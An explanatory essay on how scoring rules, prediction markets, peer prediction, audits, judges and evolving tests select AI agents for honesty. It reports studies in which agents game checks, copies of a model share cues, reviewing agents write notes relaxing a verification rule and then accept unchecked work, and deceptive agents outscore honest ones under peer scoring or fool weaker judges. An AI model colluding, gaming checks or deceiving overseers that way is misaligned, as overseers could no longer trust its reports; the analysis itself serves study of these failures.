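Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7, and an honest agent reports 0.7 while a rival reports 0.8. If the event happens, the rival's squared error is 0.04 and the honest agent's is 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the errors are 0.64 and 0.49. The rival's expected error is higher, at 0.22 against 0.21, but it wins 70% of the time because it has the lower error whenever the event happens. If some agents habitually exaggerate, copying the winners spreads the habit, even if no agent plans it.

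Asking more questions makes the rival less likely to get the better total. If the questions are independent and each event has a probability of 0.7, the rival does better only when more than three-quarters of the events happen. The chance of that is 38% with ten questions and 11% with a hundred.

More agents make the problem worse. If 1,024 agents each predict a different sequence of heads and tails for ten tosses of a fair coin, all with complete certainty, one of them will get a perfect score and beat an honest agent that reports 50% every time. On the next ten tosses, the expected Brier score of its copies is 0.5, which is worse than the honest agent's 0.25. This is regressional failure again, but here the contest also favours agents that take larger gambles.

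Witkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, propose choosing the winner by lottery, with better odds for better forecasts. For two agents and one event, the chance of winning is

1/2 + (rival's squared error − own squared error) / 2

An agent's chance of winning now rises linearly as its error falls, so the report that minimises its expected error also maximises its chance of winning. In the example, the honest agent wins 50.5% of the time instead of 30%.

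That is barely better than a coin toss, but Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no method that keeps two forecasters honest about a single event can pick the more accurate one more often. With many events, they hold a lottery for each and select the agent that wins the most lotteries. The probability of selecting the most accurate forecaster approaches 1 as the number of events grows. Agents still do best by reporting honestly, provided that learning about one event would not change their beliefs about the others.

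The lotteries need much more data than adding up the scores. With reports of 0.7 and 0.8 on events like the one above, adding up the scores picks the honest agent 95% of the time after about 230 questions, while the lotteries need about 27,000 to reach the same accuracy. An operator whose agents cannot plan for the contest may do better to add up scores over many questions. The lottery is more useful when agents know the rule and can adapt to it.

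An operator who keeps a whole population does not need to pick a single winner. If the number of copies an agent gets increases linearly with its score, honest agents get the most copies on average. Copying rules with a sharp cut-off, such as keeping only the top ten, cause the distortion.

### Paying traders to correct a price

A prediction market also pays for accuracy, and it combines the forecasts of many agents into one. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. But when there are few traders, someone who wants to trade may find nobody to trade with.

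The economist Robin Hanson solved this problem in 2003 with the market scoring rule. A sponsor posts a starting probability, and anyone may change it at any time. When the event resolves, each trader receives the score of the probability it set minus the score of the probability it replaced. The usual version uses the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule. A trader who moves the probability from *r* to *q* then receives

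*b* × ln(*q* / *r*) if the event happens, and *b* × ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *r*)) if it does not

where *b* sets the size of the stakes. A negative amount is a payment to the sponsor.

With *b* = 100 and a starting probability of 0.5, a trader who raises it to 0.7 gains 33.6 if the event happens and loses 51.1 if it doesn't. If 0.7 is the true probability, the trader gains 8.2 on average. A second trader who then raises it to 0.8 gains 13.4 or loses 40.5, for an average loss of 2.8. Traders therefore lose money on average by exaggerating, and they earn nothing by repeating information already reflected in the price, because they leave the price unchanged.

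The sponsor's cost stays limited however many agents trade, because each trader in effect pays what is owed to the previous one. The sponsor pays only the difference between the last score and the first. For a yes-or-no question that starts at 0.5, this is at most *b* × ln 2, or 69.3 in the example.

Honest trading maximizes average profit for an agent that trades once. An agent that can trade again may gain by first misleading the others and then correcting the price. Copying only the richest trader after a few events would again reward gambling, as any contest with one winner does.

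### Training models on resolved forecasts

Several research groups now use resolved questions as a training signal. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with the negative Brier score as its reward. When the program could not read a probability from an answer, a strict version of the scoring rule gave the answer the worst possible score of 1, and a softer version gave it 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%. Under the softer rule, a model whose forecasts are worse than chance would gain by making them unreadable, but an honest model would not, because its expected score is never above 0.25.

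The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that one 14-billion-parameter model trained with a proper score matched the accuracy of larger leading models and was better calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events it rates as 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

Using a proper scoring rule seems to matter more than which one is used. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained versions of a model with different scoring rules and tested them on 965 new questions. All had lower Brier scores and better calibration than the original model, and the Brier improvement was statistically significant for five of the rules. The version trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, and the one trained on the logarithmic score was best calibrated. The versions also produced different amounts of text during training,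 so the scoring rule may not explain every difference between them.

For an open question, such as who will win an election, the model has to give both an answer and a probability that the answer is right. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 such questions and 2,000 yes-or-no ones. For the open questions, adding a bonus for correct answers to the Brier reward gave better accuracy than the Brier reward alone, with an equal Brier score on validation questions. The paper suggests that this is because a correct guess made with low confidence hardly changes the Brier reward, which leaves the model little incentive to keep trying on hard questions. The bonus does not encourage overconfidence, because it does not depend on the stated probability.

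Even with a proper score, the training method can bias the forecasts. Many of these projects use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers the same question several times and learns from how each answer scored relative to the others. In its original form, GRPO divides these differences by their spread. If the forecasts are close together, this removes most of the information about how large the errors were and leaves mainly their order. For an event with a probability of 0.7, the highest forecast scores best 70% of the time, so training keeps pushing the forecasts up, even past 0.7. Without the division, the upward and downward pushes balance at 0.7.

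*AlphaBet* (2026) trains agents to update their forecasts over several dates and compares ways of normalising the rewards. It also proves that honest forecasting remains the best policy when the reward includes a penalty for badly formatted answers. The proof applies to the reward before normalisation.

### Slow answers and missing ones

Pilgrim and colleagues ran their markets for 25 rounds. If each round had to wait three months for forecasts to resolve, the experiment would take more than six years, and the models would be obsolete long before it ended. Operators who cannot wait that long have to select agents using a faster signal, such as approval. If they copy agents every week based on approval and check outcomes once a year, they are selecting mostly for approval.

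Training on questions that have already resolved avoids the delay, but the answers may appear in the text the model learned from. A model that remembers the result of an election gets an excellent Brier score without any skill at forecasting. The survey of forecasting agents warns of this risk and recommends testing on questions that were still open during training.

*FutureWorld* (2026) instead trains agents on live questions and rewards them as the answers become known. The researchers saved the model after each of eight consecutive days of training and tested every version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally improved from day to day. But daily training works only with questions that resolve quickly, and skill at predicting events a week ahead may not extend to predicting them a year ahead.

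Some questions never get a checked answer. The research group Epoch AI notes that most open math problems call for a general proof rather than an object, such as a graph, that a program can test. Its benchmark of Erdős's open problems therefore requires a proof of each conjecture or its negation in Lean, software that checks proofs. This covers far more of mathematics, but only problems that someone can state in Lean.

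The gaps in checking are larger outside mathematics and computing. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* warns against treating science as only the fields that have automatic evaluators. Complex biology, clinical medicine, ecology and social science often lack a check that is easy to run, clear and reliable.

The same bias can arise within a single task. When agents summarise medical research for doctors, a program can confirm that every cited study exists and that every dose matches the source, but not that the summary gives the right weight to a weak study. Copying the agents that pass these checks could even make the population worse at weighing evidence, if careful citation leaves less space or time for it.

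## What can be done when nobody can check the answer?

An operator who cannot check whether an agent gave a weak medical study the right weight can still ask several agents the same question and compare their answers. Peer prediction gives an agent a higher score when its answers help predict the other agents' answers. The method assumes that independent agents have little in common except the truth, so agreement is a sign that they have found it.

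### Scoring answers against other answers

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser designed the method for people who rate products and sellers (*Eliciting Informative Feedback*, 2004). Each rater reports what they observed. The system uses that report to forecast another rater's report, then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule.

Suppose half of all products are good and raters recognise quality 80% of the time. If one rater finds a product good, another will agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The system therefore treats a report of "good" as a 68% forecast that the other rater will say "good", and a report of "bad" as a 32% forecast. If the other rater is honest, a rater who liked the product expects a squared error (Brier score) of 0.22 from an honest report and 0.35 from a false one. Honest reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by being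 the only one to change.

Honest reporting is not the only equilibrium. If everyone says "good" without looking, the squared error drops to 0.10, and a rater who alone switches to "bad" gets an error of 0.46. Blind agreement therefore scores better than honesty and is just as stable. The system also needs the 50% and 80% figures in advance.

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, avoided the need for that knowledge by asking people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. For example, an answer that 30% of people give scores well if the group expected 20%, even though it is a minority view. But the guarantee of honesty requires a very large number of respondents.

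Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a rule that works with only a few raters, as long as they answer several questions:

score = agreement on the same question − agreement across different questions

An agent gets 1 if its answer matches a peer's answer to the same question and 0 otherwise. The rule then subtracts the agreement that their habits would produce anyway, which it estimates by comparing the agent's answer to one question with the peer's answer to another. The table shows average scores on yes-no questions where half the true answers are yes. The surface cue, such as the length of a text, is present in half the questions and is unrelated to the true answer.

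| Pair of agents | Agreement, same question | Agreement, different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each right 80% of the time, independently | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both always say yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both say yes when they see the cue | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One judges honestly, one follows the cue | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The subtraction removes the reward for always saying yes. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that agents receive the highest reward in the equilibrium where they work carefully and report honestly, but the proof assumes that an agent making no effort can only answer at random. Agents that follow a shared cue also make no effort, and they receive almost three times the reward of honest agents.

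### When agents share a mistake

Suppose an operator pairs agents at random and copies them according to this score. If a share *x* of the population follows the cue, a cue follower scores 0.5 × *x* on average and an honest agent scores 0.18 × (1 − *x*). When cue followers make up less than about 26% of the population, honest agents score higher and spread. Above that share, cue followers take over, whether or not any of them intends to cheat.

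No scoring formula can fully solve this problem if it uses only the agents' reports and needs no advance knowledge of how those reports are distributed. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that for any such formula, there are situations in which all agents do better by reporting an irrelevant signal that takes little effort to observe than by doing the harder, honest work. In the paper's main example, students grade one another's essays and can see the length and formatting without reading a word.

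Real models seldom all follow one cue exactly, but their errors overlap. If two agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the Dasgupta-Ghosh score is 0.18 + 0.32 × ρ. So equally accurate agents score higher when they make more of the same mistakes.

Different models can make many of the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among people. The correlation was 0.78 after removing questions whose answers may have leaked into training. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least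 one model had the right answer on 98.4%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such overlap into a number of independent votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, it is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the errors of nine judge models from seven developers were correlated (φ = 0.391), making the panel equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have all been wrong together. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements. But the panel was also equivalent to only about two independent judges when choosing the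 better of two responses.

Mixing models from different developers seems an obvious remedy, but it helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge true and false claims. Two models with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ on the false claims both accept a false claim with probability

*p*₁ × *p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

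When the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activations, error correlation (ρ) was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, and with another way of reading the activations it rose slightly. This can happen because joint acceptance, in the formula, depends on each model's error rate as well as on ρ. If two models each accept 30% of false claims, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts joint acceptance from 16.6% to 14.5%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 25% cuts it to 13.0%.

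*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to agree more when they are wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) shows that if all models are wrong together on a share β of questions, no method of choosing among their answers, including voting, can exceed an accuracy of 1 − β. On one set of hard science questions, β was close to zero when the questions were multiple-choice but positive when models had to write their own answers.

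Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. Up to 37% of the claims that two models' written answers agreed on were false, and contradictions alone showed that at least 11% were false. The check misses shared errors when the models accept the false claim and consistently reject the true one.

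Training on agreement can produce the blind equilibrium directly. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small model was rewarded when its answer to a question matched the majority of its own attempts. It ended up answering 0 to unrelated science problems, even when its working contained the correct result. The Dasgupta-Ghosh rule would have given no reward for this, because the answers also matched across questions.

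Training on majority votes does not always go wrong, however. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) compared how training on majority votes and training on correct answers change a model's weights. Across five models, the two usually pushed the weights in nearly the same direction, because the errors in the votes largely averaged out. Training on correct answers still gave better final results.

### Peer prediction with language models

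Long written answers rarely match word for word, so Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used another model to measure how much one answer helps to predict another. This model, called the expert, estimates the probability of a target agent's answer with and without seeing the answer of a source agent. The source earns

log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

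and its total is the sum over all targets. The expert never has to decide who is right.

To test the method in training, the researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it, without an answer key, to prefer the answer with the higher peer score in each of 120,000 pairs. The model recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert was about one-sixtieth its size. Training on ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge model worked less well.

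Four copies of Llama supplied the answers, and only one was told to deceive. In a separate test with Mistral-7B as the expert, deceptive agents scored below honest ones when one of the four agents was deceptive, but above them when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest agents still scored higher when there were two deceivers, but results were mixed with three. An operator who copied the top scorers could therefore spread whichever kind of agent was already common, as with the cue followers.

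Qiu and colleagues also compared the scores of individual answers with their correctness. The agents ranged from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | Correlation with correctness, peer prediction | Correlation with correctness, judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
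| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did better with small experts, while the judge did better when it was large. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can work out much of the target's answer alone, while a weak expert depends on the source, so an honest source helps it more. For a new task, they suggest trying several experts on a few questions with known answers, so the method still needs some checked answers.

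It also worked best in mathematics, where other checks are easiest to find. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, likewise ask a model how much information two responses share instead of which response is better. Their preferred score kept an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.77 under attempts at manipulation, where 0.5 is chance, while other methods could fall towards chance.

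*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) replaces peers with repeated runs of one agent. In one version, the agent answers the same question twice and loses 1 point if the answers differ. If they match, it answers other randomly chosen questions until an answer matches the first, and it gains the number of these extra questions minus 1. An agent that always says yes scores 0, because its answer to the first extra question always matches.

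On balanced yes-no questions, an agent that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors on each run, scores 0.36 on average. An agent that follows the surface cue scores 1, because it answers each question the same way on every run. The score measures how much an answer reveals about the question, as Robertson intends, and a consistently wrong answer can reveal a lot.

### Checking a few answers at random

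If the operator can establish some answers, even at great expense, random audits can make honesty worthwhile. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each audited answer that is right, nothing for one that is wrong, and a fixed amount for every answer that nobody audits. Careful work gives the right answer 80% of the time and costs 0.03 per question in computing time. Following the cue costs nothing and gives the right answer half the time. If the operator audits a share *p* of the questions, careful work pays when

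0.8 × *p* − 0.03 > 0.5 × *p*

which holds once *p* exceeds 10%. Paying 10 for a correct audited answer lowers the threshold to 1%. The result does not depend on what other agents do.

Adding peer scores to the other questions seems like a way to get by with fewer audits, but it can have the opposite effect. Suppose every agent follows the cue, and the operator applies the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule throughout, comparing audited answers with the truth and the rest with a peer. An agent that switches to careful work earns 0.3 on each audited question and 0 on the others, while a cue follower earns 0 and 0.5. Switching pays only if

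0.3 × *p* − 0.03 > 0.5 × (1 − *p*)

so the operator would have to audit more than 66% of the questions. Gao and colleagues prove that, under natural conditions, plain audits never need more checks than the known peer methods combined with audits. They also report that a grading system based on plain audits worked well over three years in a large university class.

When the operator selects agents by audited accuracy, computing costs may not affect which agents are selected, but luck does. With ten audited questions, a careful agent gets eight right on average and a cue follower gets five, but the cue follower matches or beats the careful agent about one time in nine. For the audit to work, agents must also be unable to tell which questions the operator will check.

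*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) adapts audits to a setting where one agent solves problems and another flags suspicious answers. After both have acted, a hidden random draw sends some unflagged answers to a more expensive judge, and both agents are penalized if the judge finds an error. If the judge reviews only 1% of the unflagged answers, each reviewed case must count a hundred times in the estimate, which makes the results noisy.

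### Collusion without a deal

Dasgupta and Ghosh hide the identities of raters from one another so that the raters cannot coordinate their answers. Copies of one model could still react to the same cue, because they need no messages to do so. Limiting communication can even make honest checking harder.

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two agents solve tasks and then review each other's work over ten rounds. The rule is that agents must reject a peer's work unless they have read its complete log. The logs are thousands of characters long, but the agents can exchange only about a thousand characters per round, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject everything.

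After each round, the agents learn whether the peer's work was correct. It is correct in 87% of cases, so an agent that follows the rule repeatedly learns that its rejections were wrong. Before long, agents write notes to themselves relaxing the rule, and then both agents accept work that neither has checked. Although the feedback comes from accurate checks, it rewards guessing that the peer is right. In the study by Shi and colleagues that introduced the game, agents learned less of this behavior when they had a shorter history to look back on, but agents need memory for long tasks.

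A fine for accepting bad work has to be surprisingly large to prevent this. Suppose a verdict earns 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong, with an extra fine for accepting incorrect work. If the peer is right with probability *p*, blind acceptance pays better unless the fine exceeds

(4*p* − 2) / (1 − *p*)

which is about 11 at *p* = 0.87, and 196 at *p* = 0.99. The more reliable the agents are, the harder it is to make them check one another.

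Luo and colleagues instead rewarded agents for having evidence, in the form of a log. Accepting work without the log scored −1 whether or not the work was correct, rejecting it without the log scored 0, and a correct verdict with the log scored 1. After training, the share of rounds in which both agents accepted unverified work fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, with no detectable change in how well they did their own tasks. Trained agents still accepted work when the full log arrived. This method requires a program that checks whether the evidence has arrived, which is often easier than checking whether the answer is right.

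### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking feature of the social network X, uses a method called bridging, which favours notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful. Volunteers propose notes on misleading posts, others rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful, and an algorithm decides which notes everyone sees. When the feature was a pilot called Birdwatch, a note needed 84% helpful ratings, so a large group of like-minded raters could get a slanted one published. The platform switched to bridging in March 2022, as *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) documents.

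Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, predict each rating, where 1 is helpful and 0 is unhelpful, as

rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is the overall mean, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, and *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is after accounting for the other terms. The factors *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, and their product is high when the two match. The algorithm learns this scale from the ratings, without using anyone's stated politics. It uses *i*ₙ as the note's score.

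Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have −1, all are equally generous, and μ is 0.5. A partisan note gets a helpful rating from all 80 raters on one side and none on the other. The model predicts these ratings exactly with *i*ₙ = 0 and *f*ₙ = 0.5, so the note scores 0 even though 80% of raters found it helpful. A second note gets 70% helpful ratings from each side. Its ratings don't vary with viewpoint, so *f*ₙ = 0 and *i*ₙ = 0.2, and it scores higher than the first note.

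Published Community Notes have a good record. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who run the system, cites a study that found 97% of examined notes on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. It also cites a 46% drop in reposts once a note appears. These figures cover only notes that passed the filter, so they do not show how many accurate notes failed to pass. The system is also slow, because somebody has to write a note and it needs about ten ratings before it can appear. Among notes still awaiting a decision, 54% had fewer than ten.

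Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes, but people still rate them. In June 2026, one system built by the Community Notes team wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown to the public. On posts where another writer had also proposed a note, it was first 60% of the time. The number of notes shown per day has risen by 86% since AI writers joined.

These writers work under strong selection. Their daily limit depends on their hit rate, calculated as the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by all their notes with enough ratings. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. The team's own writer also drafts several versions, picks the one ranked highest by a model trained on past ratings, and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed.

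All of this selects for approval across camps, which is harder to win than approval from one camp but does not check the facts. If people on both sides believe the same myth, a note repeating it can score well. The study behind the 97% figure predates AI writers, so it cannot show whether notes have stayed accurate under this extra selection. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) compares human and AI notes using *i*ₙ, which also measures approval. Replacing the human raters with similar language models would weaken the method further, because bridging needs raters that disagree in consistent ways.

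### A judge that hears both sides

Peer prediction and bridging both make it hard for an agent to succeed when it is right and everyone else is wrong. In a debate, two agents argue for different answers and a judge model picks one, so a lone agent with a good argument can win. Each debater also has a reason to point out the other's mistakes, which the judge might otherwise miss. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers.

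Judges are easiest to mislead when the agents are much more capable than they are. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, judge models did worse than random guessing at telling honest from deceptive agents when the agents were 5 to 20 times their size. Those judges rated individual answers without seeing an opposing argument, so a debate might have helped them. They also had at most 7 billion parameters, and a stronger judge would probably not be misled by the same answers. Still, an operator who uses last year's trusted model to select among this year's agents creates a similar capability gap.

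Adding judges offers little protection if they share misconceptions. On 51 of 1,000 questions, all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Judges, like the client in the Bidding Arena, cannot check claims about private facts.

Suppose three agents repeat a common misconception about a drug and a fourth correctly contradicts them. Peer prediction would probably favour the three, and so would bridging if the misconception is common in every camp. A judge could side with the fourth agent, but only if it can follow the argument and doesn't already believe the misconception too strongly. The fourth agent has the best chance if it can cite a passage in the trial report that the judge can look up, because that part of the dispute then no longer depends on anyone's opinion.

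## Do better tests keep a population honest?

An operator who catches agents gaming a test can write a better one. The agents are then selected on the new test, and any behavior that passes it without serving the target spreads in turn. Researchers have studied this process over many rounds in several models and experiments, some with a fixed test and others with a test that changes along with the agents.

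### Beliefs that test well

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates a population of AI models that evaluators select with a test of good behaviour. Each model is a list of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers. Its signal is its effect on the test score, and its true value is the good or harm it does in the world. On the question site, "always name a source, even if you have to invent one" would have a positive signal in a test that counts citations, but a negative true value. Eicher calls such beliefs deceptive, although no simulated model intends to deceive anyone.

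The outcome depends on two parameters. The correlation between signal and true value, ρ, measures how good the test is. The strength of selection, β, sets how much the score matters. A model with score *F* becomes a parent with a probability proportional to e^(β*F*), so a model that scores 0.1 more than another leaves about 1.1 times as many copies at β = 1, and 4.5 times as many at β = 15.

If signal and true value are both normally distributed around zero, the share of beliefs that are deceptive at the start is

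1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / (2π)

The share of all beliefs that are deceptive, meaning that they raise a model's test score but do harm, is 25% at ρ = 0, 17% at ρ = 0.5, about 10% at ρ = 0.8 and zero at ρ = 1. Half of all beliefs raise the score, so the deceptive share among those is twice as large. At ρ = 0.8, about one in five beliefs that raise the score does harm.

### From exact copies to mutation

The simulation has five levels, numbered 0 to 4, and most of them add a complication. At Levels 0 and 1, children are exact copies of their parents and the test never changes.

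Level 0 varied one parameter at a time. At ρ = 0, the deceptive share rose from 25% to 35% and the average true value stayed close to zero. At ρ = 1, no deceptive beliefs remained and the average true value was 0.40. The final test scores were nearly the same in both cases, between 0.39 and 0.43, so an operator who saw only the scores could not have told the two populations apart.

Stronger selection (higher β) mostly changed how fast the population settled. It settled almost at once at β = 15 and took much longer at low β, but the final deceptive share stayed between 19% and 21% across all settings. With exact copying, selection can only choose among the models present at the start. Once the descendants of one or a few founders have taken over, the remaining models hardly differ, so a larger β makes little difference. How much good the surviving models do depends mainly on ρ.

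Level 1 varied both parameters together, with much the same result. When ρ was below 0.6, stronger selection was associated with slightly lower true value, but the effect was too weak to show up in the deceptive share.

Level 2 replaced the single distribution with three clusters of beliefs. Benign beliefs have an average signal of 0.7 and an average true value of 0.7. Deceptive ones have the same average signal but an average true value of −0.7, and neutral ones have averages of 0.2 and 0.1. The test therefore cannot separate benign from deceptive beliefs, and it selects against neutral ones. When a tenth of the beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, 32% of the final population's beliefs were deceptive. When half did, the final share was 55%.

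The jump from 10% to 32% overstates the effect of selection. If the other beliefs are evenly divided between the benign and neutral clusters, removing every neutral belief would raise the deceptive cluster's share only to 18%. Much of the remaining difference probably arises because the 10% includes only beliefs from the deceptive cluster, while the 32% includes every belief with a positive signal and a negative true value. Some neutral beliefs meet that definition from the start because their average true value is barely above zero.

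Level 3 added mutation, which replaces some of a child's beliefs with others drawn at random. This gave selection new variation to act on in every generation, and the strength of selection affected scores much more. At β = 15, the average score reached 0.96 with mutation, compared with 0.70 without it. But the true value with mutation fell from −0.058 at β = 1 to −0.083 at β = 15.

Level 3 also let each question activate beliefs that resemble it, so related beliefs tend to affect the score together. Eicher compares this, another case of correlated traits, to genetic linkage, in which a gene spreads because it sits close to a useful one. Combined with mutation, this activation raised the average score to 0.99.

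### Changing the test

At Level 4 the evaluators respond. They can replace old questions with new ones aimed at common deceptive beliefs, or become better at telling good beliefs from bad ones, so that ρ rises over time. Eicher compared each change with a basic version of the simulation:

- **Changing the questions** left the score about the same and lowered the true value by 0.060.
- **Improving the evaluators** cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points and lowered the score by 0.101. True value rose by 0.048, just short of statistical significance.
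- **Doing both, with mutation,** cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised the true value by 0.122, with no detectable change in the score.

Mutation alone raised the score by 0.150. Eicher concludes that no single measure is enough and the three work together: mutation supplies better variants, the changing questions select against harmful ones, and the improving evaluators keep that selection aimed at the right trait. The paper also concludes that the combination produces a higher test score, but the results do not show this.

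The simulation did not include pairs of measures, so two might work as well as three. The conclusion about better evaluators also depends on counting lower scores as a harm. Eicher calls the lower score "economically destructive" because models that score well attract users. But scores should fall when a test stops giving credit for harmful beliefs, and an operator who cares about the target loses nothing when they do.

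The poor result for new questions alone is harder to explain. Eicher suggests that targeting common deceptive beliefs may disrupt the population for a while before it adapts. The simulated evaluators also had a large advantage over real ones, because they could identify which common beliefs were deceptive. Real evaluators would have to find that out first, perhaps through random audits.

The simulation assumes that beliefs act independently, that each model holds the same number of them, and that their true values are mostly fixed. All evaluators judge the same way. Harmful beliefs carry no separate penalty, so no customer abandons a model because of the damage it does. The simulated models do not try to work out what the test rewards, though real agents may. Eicher proposes adding such an adversary in later work. The results come from invented distributions, not measurements of language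 models, so they are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

### Tests that evolve against their solvers

Computer scientists tried changing tests long before language models. In *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) bred sorting networks, which are fixed lists of instructions of the form "compare these two positions and swap the numbers if they are out of order". Hillis wanted a network that could sort any 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible. The best known network used 60.

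When the tests were random lists of numbers, populations of 65,536 networks stopped improving, and the best network used 65 comparisons. After the first few generations, nearly all the surviving networks passed most of the tests. A test that every network passes gives them all the same score, so it contributes nothing to the covariance in the Price equation.

Hillis then let the tests evolve as well. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 lists, and its score was the number of lists that a neighbouring network failed to sort. If many networks shared a flaw, parasites that exposed it multiplied until the flaw became a disadvantage. The best network now used 61 comparisons, one more than the record. The runs also needed less computing per generation, because a few targeted tests replaced many easy ones.

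The tests could change freely here because they all applied the same fixed standard, which was whether the list ended up in order. No parasite could gain by having a sorted list marked wrong.

#### What goes wrong

Later researchers found that such contests often stall. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the Fittest*, describe three common failures. In cycling, the two sides keep returning to the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. In overspecialisation, solvers become good at beating their current opponents and little else. In disengagement, one side becomes so strong that it wins every contest.

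Disengagement does the most obvious damage to selection. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge demonstrate it with a game in which each player is a string of 100 zeros and ones, and the player with more ones wins. If mutation treats both populations alike, each pushes the other up to 100 ones. If mutation favours ones in the first population and zeros in the second, the first can break away. Once every member of the second population loses every contest, its better members no longer leave more copies than its worse ones. Mutation alone would then carry the second population towards about 25 ones. Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, also warn that a nearly optimal population tends to degenerate during disengagement.

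A win rate is weak evidence of whether agents are improving. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, distinguish a player's performance against its opponents from its performance on an external measure. If agents keep passing half of a changing set of tests, the agents and the tests may both be improving, or both may be getting worse.

#### Milder tests and longer memories

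One remedy for disengagement is to stop rewarding tests for being unbeatable. In a method that Cartlidge and Bullock developed, a test that defeats a share *x* of the solvers gets the score

2*x*/*v* − *x*²/*v*²

where *v* lies between 0.5 and 1. At *v* = 1, harder tests always score higher. At *v* = 0.5, a test scores highest when it defeats half of the solvers, and a test that defeats all of them scores zero. This keeps tests at a level where they can tell solvers apart. It would be a poor rule for safety tests, though, because a question that exposes the one dangerous agent in a thousand would score almost nothing and disappear.

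Keeping old opponents helps against cycling. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini write and modify programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. They first evolved each program against a single human-written opponent. Of the 294 opponents, 96% lost to or tied with at least one evolved program. But the average evolved program beat or tied only 28% of them, so each had mostly learned to beat the opponent it trained on.

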